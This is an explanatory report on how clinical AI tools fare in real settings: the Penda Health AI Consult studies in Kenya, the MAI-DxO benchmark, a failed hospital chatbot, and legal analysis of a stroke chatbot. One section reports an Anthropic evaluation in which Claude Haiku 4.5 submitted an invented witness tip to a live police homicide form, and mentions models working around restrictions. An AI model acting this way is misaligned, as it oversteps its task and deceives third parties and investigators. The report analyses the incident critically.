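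Better answers may not be easier to use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to establish much, but the pattern would help explain why participants in the UK experiment could not pick out the good suggestions.

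Neither of these 2026 papers measures what patients decide after using a newer model, so they do not settle whether the gap persists. A developer could find out by repeating the UK experiment with a current model. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of user testing before any chatbot gives medical advice to the public.

### AI Consult: a second opinion inside the patient record

Trained clinicians might use a model better than the public does, since they know which symptoms matter and can recognise a bad suggestion. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this with a tool called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who train in medicine for about three years, complete an internship, and often work without a doctor to consult.

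Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works. The clinician types notes into an electronic record as usual. Whenever the clinician finishes one of the important fields, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and explain what Penda's clinics can offer. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within three seconds:

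- **Green** means the model found no concerns. The clinician sees a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- **Red** means a serious risk to the patient. A message covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician may still leave the decision unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked a blood test showing that the patient was also anaemic. AI Consult flagged the low haemoglobin and small red blood cells, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

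Penda reached this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Clinicians who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick. The tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

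None of these problems would have shown up in a test of GPT-4o alone. Penda found them because its staff watched clinicians at work and asked them for complaints. Other organisations have discovered such mismatches so late that they had to withdraw the tool.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda and OpenAI studied the tool between January and April 2025. At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians, which put 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the comparison group. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its table add up to 39,579.

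A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They scored each record from 1 to 5 in four categories, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main part of the study, the AI group made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

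These percentages are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Combined with the relative reductions, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%. The benefit was substantial, but almost half of the patients still received treatment with a significant error by the panel's standards.

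The main weakness is that the panel saw only the record. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A clinician who examined a child's ears but did not write it down would look worse than one who recorded the same exam. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. This worry is strongest for history-taking, which showed the largest effect, and weaker for errors such as prescribing the wrong drug, which also became less common.

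Two physicians who rated the same record often disagreed. Their agreement on whether there was an error in the treatment was not far above chance (kappa 0.22). This disagreement makes the estimates less precise but should not favour either group, since the raters did not know which group each record came from. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it, so independent confirmation would be useful.

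Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered. Oddly, patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had wanted medicine and got it.

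### What "active deployment" involved

For the first month, Penda gave clinicians some training and otherwise left them to use the tool. It tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. For the comparison group, it ran AI Consult silently and recorded the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts had little effect on what clinicians did.

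In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. It had three parts:

- **Connection.** Managers and respected colleagues at each clinic explained what the tool was good and bad at. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care.
- **Measurement.** Penda monitored each clinician's left-in-red rate and offered personal coaching. Some clinicians had been writing up visits after the patient had already collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to type as they went along.
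- **Incentives.** Penda told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues and praised those who used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterwards. Clinicians in the AI group also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

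The coaching may not explain all of this change, which Korom and colleagues treat as evidence for active deployment. Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month, and clinicians had longer to get used to it. A cleaner test would have coached only some of the clinicians who had the tool. Ranking clinicians on a rate also encourages them to improve the rate. They can clear a red alert by treating the patient differently or by adding a sentence to the notes, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

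Clinicians spent longer on visits with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves ten to twelve minutes for each.

Two deaths during the study show how much depended on the clinician seeing the alerts. A young adult in the comparison group died after coming in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The silent version of AI Consult had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during the first month. AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

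### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing it.

Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They randomized clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learned something from AI Consult while treating one patient could apply it to the next, even without the tool. Staff phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each was in. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors then decided which cases counted as treatment failure. Reasons included returning with the same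 symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from an error such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

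### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the tool, but the adjusted ratio favours it. The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse regardless of the tool.

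A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures in each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with it because most of the patients who got it were at Clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjustment in the Kenyan trial effectively compares patients within the same clinic, and also accounts for differences in failure rates between clinicians. The adjusted result is more reliable here because the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic.

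The estimates for individual clinics fit this explanation, with 14 of the 16 favouring the tool. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

News reports can give the wrong impression of such a result. Michigan Public describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the adjusted reduction in the odds of failure, but the actual number of failures was higher with the tool.

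Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevents about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 failures prevented to one extra failure. They designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

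Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. It started four days after the earlier study ended, in almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before and learned from it. The two-week follow-up was also short. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, he might have had no problems within 14 days, and the visit would have been counted as a success.

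The notes improved again. In 2,000 records, the expert panel was more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But several specific decisions hardly changed. Clinicians with AI Consult were no better at prescribing antibiotics for patients with a fever or at starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small, with fewer than 200 patients per group, but they strengthen the suspicion that the tool improves clinicians' notes more than the care they give.

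### Good alerts that clinicians only partly followed

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 49.4% as definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% as mostly so, about 92% in total. It considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

Following only part of an alert's advice can be sensible, since an alert may contain several recommendations. The clinician who missed the anaemia, for example, could reasonably have added the diagnosis and left further tests for later. The panel allowed for this by judging whether each clinician's response was justified, and it concluded that 716 of the 1,000 were not. At least 521 of the 805 responses that followed the advice partly or not at all were therefore unjustified, even if all 195 that followed it fully were too.

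The trial did not establish why. In the 2025 survey, clinicians said the tool's advice sometimes changed during a visit. They also said it could recommend drugs they did not have and that it advised against injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting. Njeri finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the rest are rarely wrong. An expert with time to read an alert may rate it as appropriate even if it doesn't help a busy clinician.

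Clinicians in the trial were also free to ignore the advice, and they had no extra incentives to follow it, unlike in the previous months, when there had been coaching and rankings. The trial therefore measures the effect of making such a tool available in a clinic under ordinary conditions, which is what a health service needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. It does not show what would happen if clinicians acted on every good alert.

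The model cost four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile. The trial found no sign that the tool caused harm, but harm serious enough to put patients in hospital was rare in both groups, so the trial could not rule out a small increase in such harm.

### MAI-DxO: the same question without the people

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a case, ask questions, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

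These cases are harder than exam questions in that the system starts with little information and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). A separate LLM, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals each finding only on request. The benchmark therefore tests the ability to choose the right questions, which the chatbots in the UK experiment lacked.

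An earlier version of the research compared MAI-DxO with 21 physicians who had no access to their usual resources. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that this took away the books and colleagues that modern medicine depends on. In the 2026 results, access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but it was still less than half of MAI-DxO's. The physicians still worked alone, however, and in practice a specialist or a team would handle cases this difficult. The study shows that MAI-DxO is much better than a single generalist at these simulated cases, but not how it compares with a good hospital department.

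Much of the improvement came from the underlying models, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. The best results used GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are much newer than the GPT-4o used in the Kenyan and British studies. These results don't show that the problems in those studies have gone away, because the benchmark leaves out the steps where most of the models' value was lost. The Gatekeeper answers from a complete case file, while a real patient may forget when the pain began, misunderstand a question or leave out something embarrassing. The benchmark also doesn't require anyone to believe the diagnosis or change a prescription because of it.

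Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The study will show whether the system can get from patients the information that the Gatekeeper supplies on request. It would take a trial like the one in Kenya to find out whether doctors act on the system's conclusions and whether patients are better off when they do.

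## Case studies: deployed systems that did not fit their setting

A trial usually tests a tool for a few months, in a setting that the organisers keep as stable as they can. A hospital that buys the tool may want to use it for years, while its staff, rules and other software change. Case studies can follow a tool through these changes. In one case, a chatbot did well in a single department, but the hospital abandoned it less than fifteen months after offering it to the others.

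### ChatAI: from pilot to launch

Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, studied a government hospital with about 2,000 beds in a Southeast Asian country. They use the pseudonym "ChatAI" for both a startup and its product, a phone app that answered staff's typed questions by looking up answers in the hospital's directory, duty rosters, drug information, laboratory test catalogue and clinical guidelines. The app's usefulness therefore depended on how complete and current the hospital's data were.

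The hospital's Innovation Centre, a unit that tries out new technology, piloted ChatAI in the emergency department from May 2020 to mid-2021. The app cut the time doctors took to find roster information from two or three minutes to five to ten seconds. The Centre then proposed the app for doctors and nurses throughout the hospital. It began that project in April 2023 and launched the app on 11 December.

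By then, more than two years after the pilot, the hospital had introduced a new electronic patient record and a new system of shared folders, which gave staff other ways to find information. The pilot had shown that ChatAI was faster than the methods emergency doctors used in 2020, but this did not establish that it would be faster than the methods other staff had in 2023.

Managers doubted that ChatAI would make the whole hospital more efficient, so they bought only 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. They were prepared to pay for 2,000 in the second year if people used the first batch. To comply with government data security rules, the hospital also had to install a copy of ChatAI on a secure cloud system, which was expensive to set up and run.

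Yeow and colleagues conducted 16 interviews between March 2024 and May 2025. Twelve were with doctors, nurses and pharmacists who used ChatAI, three with the Innovation Centre's team, and one with a leader of the company. They also read the minutes of 19 meetings between the Centre and the company, some held after the hospital had shut the app down.

### Early mismatches and a partial repair

To organise this evidence, Yeow and colleagues used a model of organisations that Davis and colleagues published in 2014. It has six elements: goals, people, processes, technology, infrastructure and culture. Stakeholders, finances and regulation influence all six from outside. Culture turned out not to matter much in this case, possibly because staff across the hospital shared the same one. The other five elements clashed in several ways soon after the launch:

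- **Goals, people and technology.** The Centre wanted to help staff find information quickly, but the hospital's other new systems served the same goal, and the Centre had no power to make departments choose ChatAI. The first licences went to senior doctors, many of whom could already find what they needed on their office computers.
- **Technology, people and processes.** A representative of each department had to choose its documents, upload them and keep them up to date. This was extra work, with no obvious benefit to the person doing it.
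- **Technology, infrastructure and people.** To protect its data, the pharmacy converted its files from Excel to PDF before sharing them. ChatAI could not extract answers from a PDF. It replied to questions about drugs by attaching the whole file, which the user then had to open and search.

The PDF problem was partly technical, and current LLMs can read such files. But a better chatbot would still have been redundant for a doctor with a computer on the desk, and someone would still have had to upload the documents.

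Few people used ChatAI at first, so the Centre reassigned inactive users' licences to nurses and junior doctors, who spend the day moving around the hospital. It also ran workshops, put up posters, and had the handbook for residents (doctors training in a specialty) added to ChatAI. Licence activations and queries both rose fourfold.

This suggests that much of the early problem was who had the app. However, the fourfold rise started from a low level, and activations were bound to increase when the Centre gave unused licences to new people. The rise in queries is better evidence that those people found ChatAI useful. Even so, when the Centre reviewed the project at the end of its first year, it found that staff were using the app far too little.

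### First-order and second-order misalignments

While the Centre was solving the early problems, changes from outside the project created new ones. Yeow and colleagues call a mismatch first-order if such a change causes it directly, and second-order if it follows from a first-order mismatch.

After the hospital installed ChatAI, the external agency that managed its IT announced that it would have to approve all further uploads as part of the hospital's data control rules. Department representatives now had to fill in a request form and wait. They became even less willing to update ChatAI, and the agency could not keep up with the requests it did receive. This was a first-order misalignment between the technology and the people and processes that supplied its data.

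Another change affected the duty rosters, which users looked up most often. ChatAI took them from an old system that the hospital planned to replace around July 2024. The Centre and the company tried to connect ChatAI to the new roster app, but the app had no tool for this, and a government rule on approved web domains also prevented it. ChatAI therefore lost access to current rosters about seven months after its launch. Here the first-order misalignment was between the technology and the hospital's infrastructure.

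Meanwhile, some departments began using more advanced features of the shared folders, which staff could also open on their phones. These departments no longer needed ChatAI for the same documents.

Late or missing uploads made ChatAI's information less complete and less current, which led to second-order misalignments among the users. People who relied on it to find out whom to call could no longer reach the right person and switched to the new roster app. Departments that shared documents through the folders stopped using ChatAI.

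The distinction is useful for deciding what to fix. Training could not have brought back the rosters, but a manager who saw only that staff were abandoning ChatAI might have ordered more workshops, especially since the Centre's earlier campaign had worked. The distinction is less helpful for the shared folders, because ChatAI becoming redundant and people no longer using it are hardly two separate misalignments.

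### Why the hospital shut it down

At the end of the first year, managers had to decide whether to expand to 2,000 licences. The Innovation Centre compared costs and benefits. The hospital was paying for licences, monthly cloud hosting and staff to support the users, while other systems had already taken over some of ChatAI's functions. The Centre recommended closing ChatAI, and the hospital did so on 28 February 2025.

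ChatAI's failure did not necessarily harm the hospital. Staff could still find rosters and documents on their phones, and the hospital stopped paying for a service that few of them used. Yeow and colleagues did not measure how patients were affected at any stage.

Management's caution may have contributed to the low use it was meant to guard against. When only one employee in six can have an app, a department representative has little reason to spend time on its data, and poor data give licence holders less reason to use it. Buying 6,000 licences at the start might have broken this cycle, but it might also have led to the same failure at six times the cost.

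The approval rule is harder to judge because no one from the IT agency was interviewed. Yeow and colleagues also checked their interpretation with the Innovation Centre, whose project they were explaining. An agency official might have defended the rule as a reasonable protection for sensitive data, or said that the Centre should have asked about it sooner.

Yeow and colleagues advise hospitals to forecast changes to their other software before they introduce an AI tool, and to involve regulators early and throughout. For ChatAI, it would have been most useful to ask whether the hospital planned to replace the roster system and whether the new one could share its data. Penda Health could correct many of AI Consult's early problems by changing the tool or coaching its clinicians, but the Centre could not change the roster app or the government's rules.

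### Three earlier cases from medicine

Earlier cases show other kinds of mismatch, and some of them were also technical failures.

Google developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the eye. In tests on stored images, it was about as accurate as specialists. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use by nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system could give a result within minutes, whereas patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. But in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too poor, partly because many clinics had no room that they could darken. The procedure was to refer these patients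 to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

The technology did not fit the clinics' infrastructure. The system was designed to reject blurred or dark images to avoid unreliable results, but a model that could read poorer photographs would have suited the clinics better. Google's researchers then changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone referred the patient. Despite these early problems, the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy in a later study at nine Thai sites, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022.

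Epic, a large American supplier of patient record software, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found that it gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and chance would give 50%. At the threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts would have been correct.

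This was a technical failure, because the model was bad at its one task in that hospital. It was also a mismatch between the model and a new setting, which Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model before using it. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

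The model might have disappointed clinicians even if it had scored better. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics promptly. Clinicians had already started treating many of the others, and an alert adds little once a patient is on antibiotics.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The study compares 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted their future healthcare costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. At the score that triggered automatic selection,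 Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Here the mismatch was between the program's goal and the people it served. The program predicted costs well for both groups, so testing it against its formal target would have revealed no problem. If the developer intended it to find sick people, it was also technically misaligned, because cost was a bad proxy, and LaCroix would place the problem on the objectives axis. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. A socio-technical misalignment can therefore sometimes have a technical remedy, provided someone compares the target with what people need.

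### A false tip to the police

Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, with a form asking the public for information. On 18 July 2026, Claude filled in and submitted the form, affecting people who had nothing to do with the model.

The model wrote the tip as an invented witness who remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

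Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four kinds, one of which is a model wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

It describes the real-world impact of all of them as minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic says most of the behaviour was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That does not explain the police tip well, since the instructions left Claude free to submit forms. Claude's error was to treat a murder inquiry as a suitable place for an invented example.

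This was a technical failure, and Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. But the company had also chosen to run the test on live websites. If the police site had been simulated, the same false tip would have been only a useful test result.

The delay was a separate, organisational failure. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune reports that the police heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October, nine days later. If Novaknown's date is right, most of the delay, which the police called "unacceptable", came before Anthropic found the tip.

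The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police could hardly have found it themselves. This filtering also prevented most of the possible harm, but Anthropic had no control over it. If the tip had got through, a detective could have started work on it the next morning, long before the log review ten weeks later. Better training alone would not have shortened that delay. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

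### Comparing the cases: eleven challenges

*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) offers a common vocabulary for cases like these. It lists eleven challenges, arranged along the path from collecting data to acting on a prediction. Reinmund first studied a programme in England that used machine learning to help prevent falls among older people, spending more than 100 hours observing the work and holding 53 interviews over six months. The team then reviewed 22 studies that had followed similar tools over time, and asked 15 practitioners in five workshops to sort the problems by when they arise. The table matches the eleven challenges with the medical cases above.

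| Stage | Challenge | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Data inconsistencies | ChatAI could not extract answers from PDFs |
| Gather data | Poor environmental conditions | Thai clinics were too bright for good photographs |
| Gather data | Data restrictions | ChatAI needed approval for uploads and lost the rosters |
| Interpret output | Hidden predictors | No clear match |
| Interpret output | Mismatched objectives | The care programme used cost in place of need |
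| Interpret output | Decision point disconnect | Residents on the move at first had no ChatAI licence |
| Initiate action | Insufficient causal information | No clear match |
| Initiate action | Value conflicts | No clear match |
| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | Rejected photographs led to extra referrals |
| Several stages | Limited understanding | Hospitals could not fully inspect Epic's model |
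| Several stages | Additional labour | Departments had to keep ChatAI's data up to date |

Reinmund and colleagues give examples of the three challenges without a match. Hidden predictors are information available to staff but not to the model, such as how a patient looks. The falls programme lacked causal information. People there studied the factors behind a prediction to decide which service to offer, but found that nobody could change those factors. The evaluation of a tool for eye doctors exposed a value conflict over a clinician's right to disagree.

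The framework distinguishes ChatAI, whose troubles began with its data, from the cost-based program, which had good data but the wrong target. Reinmund and colleagues argue that mismatched objectives often arise when managers settle on a prediction target early, for example to save money, without considering what frontline staff need to decide.

However, it fits some of the cases poorly. Reinmund and colleagues expect mismatched objectives to make staff rely on a tool selectively, but the cost-based program did harm because hospitals relied on it and its users could not easily see that equally sick patients were getting different scores. None of the eleven challenges covers a rival system that makes a tool redundant, which was a large part of ChatAI's decline. The police tip does not fit naturally under any of them either, because the model acted without a professional first interpreting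 its output.

The framework's good match with the Thai clinics is also weak support for it, because Reinmund and colleagues built it using 22 studies, including the one by Beede and colleagues. Reinmund and colleagues call their account of how the challenges arise provisional.

### Selection, hindsight and the missing comparison

Researchers and journalists write about these systems because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often AI tools fail to fit their setting. They probably also give a distorted picture of why tools fail. A rejected photograph is easy to notice, but the bias in the cost-based program was found only because outside researchers obtained both its scores and the patients' health records. Similar problems may remain hidden wherever nobody has access to such data.

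In one respect, this objection applies less to ChatAI than to the other cases. The hospital invited Yeow and colleagues to study it in 2023, well before anyone knew how the project would end, so its failure was not why they studied it. However, a chatbot that had quietly succeeded would be less likely to appear in a discussion of misalignment.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for their account. Some of the interviews and meetings took place after the shutdown, when everyone involved had a reason to look for an explanation. The minutes start in May 2024, five months after the launch, so the account of the pilot and the first months relies heavily on memory. If ChatAI had succeeded, the limit of 1,000 licences might now look prudent, and the extra work for departments might look like a normal part of introducing new software. Successful tools have mismatches too, and a researcher who checks for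 them against a list of elements will nearly always find some.

The studies of the sepsis model and the cost-based program depend less on such explanations, because they compared predictions with patients' records. No equivalent comparison exists for ChatAI. No similar hospital kept its old roster system, so nobody can say whether ChatAI would have stayed in use if its rosters had remained intact, or whether the approval rule or the shared folders would have ended its use anyway.

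The app's query logs could have narrowed down the cause. If people who mostly asked about rosters stopped using it after July 2024 while those who mostly asked about drugs continued, the roster change would be the likely cause. If both groups stopped at the same rate, the better explanation would be something that affected everyone, such as stale data or the convenience of the shared folders.

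## Legal analysis: how regulation shapes design choices

The hospital that bought ChatAI learned only after installing it that government rules would restrict its uploads and block its access to the rosters. Developers can find most legal constraints earlier, while the design is still easy to change, because the laws are public. A legal analysis identifies which laws would apply to each possible version of a planned system. It can show what a company would have to prove before selling a version, but not whether that version would help patients.

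*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. Patients would receive the chatbot when they leave hospital. It would answer questions about their health, collect questionnaires about their recovery, and encourage them to follow medical advice. More than half of stroke survivors have long-term physical or cognitive problems, and many feel abandoned once they are home.

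Few health chatbots become approved products. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which was approved as a medical device in the EU, the US or Australia as of September 2024. Yet 59% of them posed as a medical expert, such as a doctor or nurse.

### Intended purpose and the four classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software only if its intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a person's disease. The manufacturer declares the intended purpose, and regulators assess it. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a flat wooden stick, which is a food accessory if a company sells it for ice lollies but a medical device if the company sells it for holding down a patient's tongue during an examination.

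Suggesting a daily walk to improve wellbeing is ordinary wellness advice in an app for the general public, but the same suggestion may count as therapy in an app for stroke survivors that presents walking as a way to recover movement. Medical device law is therefore socio-technical to some extent, because whether it applies to software depends on the intended users and stated purpose as well as the code.

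Software that counts as a device belongs to one of four classes, mainly under the regulation's Rule 11:

- **Class I** covers medical software that fits none of the higher classes, such as a fertility calculator based on a validated method.
- **Class IIa** covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or that monitors processes in the body.
- **Class IIb** applies if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health or make surgery necessary, or if an error in monitoring vital signs could put a patient in immediate danger.
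- **Class III** applies if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

A manufacturer can certify a Class I product itself. For Class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The review becomes more thorough with each higher class. A product with several functions takes the class of its riskiest function.

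Under Rule 11, software's class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, so making the software more accurate would not lower it. The hospital software that predicts which patients will get worse overnight informs treatment decisions, so it belongs at least in Class IIa, and probably higher, because a patient it misses could die.

### Ten questions about one chatbot

Marsfeldt and colleagues used the QOC (questions, options and criteria) method. Two human–computer interaction researchers who had worked on a stroke chatbot in the Czech Republic listed the questions a designer has to answer and several options for each. The criteria came from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act. The two researchers assessed every option against these laws, then four legal scholars independently checked the assessments and sent written comments.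 The group reached agreement after three rounds of this, and a stroke clinician checked whether the result was medically plausible.

The table gives an example of a choice at each end for all ten questions.

| Design question | Lighter duties | Heavier duties, or a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it for? | Anyone who downloads it | Stroke patients leaving hospital |
| What role does it play? | Looking up an appointment | Judging whether symptoms mean a stroke |
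| How directly does it guide action? | Listing the signs of a stroke | Telling this user to seek emergency care |
| Does it speak first? | One tip of the day for everybody | Advice prompted by the user's diagnosis |
| What data does it need? | General health information | The user's medical record |
| How does it produce answers? | From a fixed script | By generating new text each time |
| What if users reveal health details? | It ignores them | It adapts its advice to them |
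| What are the questionnaires for? | Research on large groups | Decisions about one patient's treatment |
| How does it respond to signs of danger? | It shows a helpline number | It alerts a clinician |
| How hard does it push? | Reminders the user can decline | Deception, or pressure that exploits fear |

The method turns the vague question of whether the chatbot is legal into choices that designers and lawyers can discuss together. The agreement among the four scholars behind it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they appear to be the paper's four co-authors from Masaryk University in Brno, and no regulator or notified body took part. Marsfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may interpret the rules differently and caution against treating the analysis as a compliance blueprint.

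The answer to the first question would very probably make the chatbot under study a medical device whatever else it did, because a hospital would give it to stroke patients as part of their care. The other design choices would mainly affect its device class. To isolate the effects of those choices, most of the analysis instead assumes a chatbot that is not for any particular disease and not part of hospital care.

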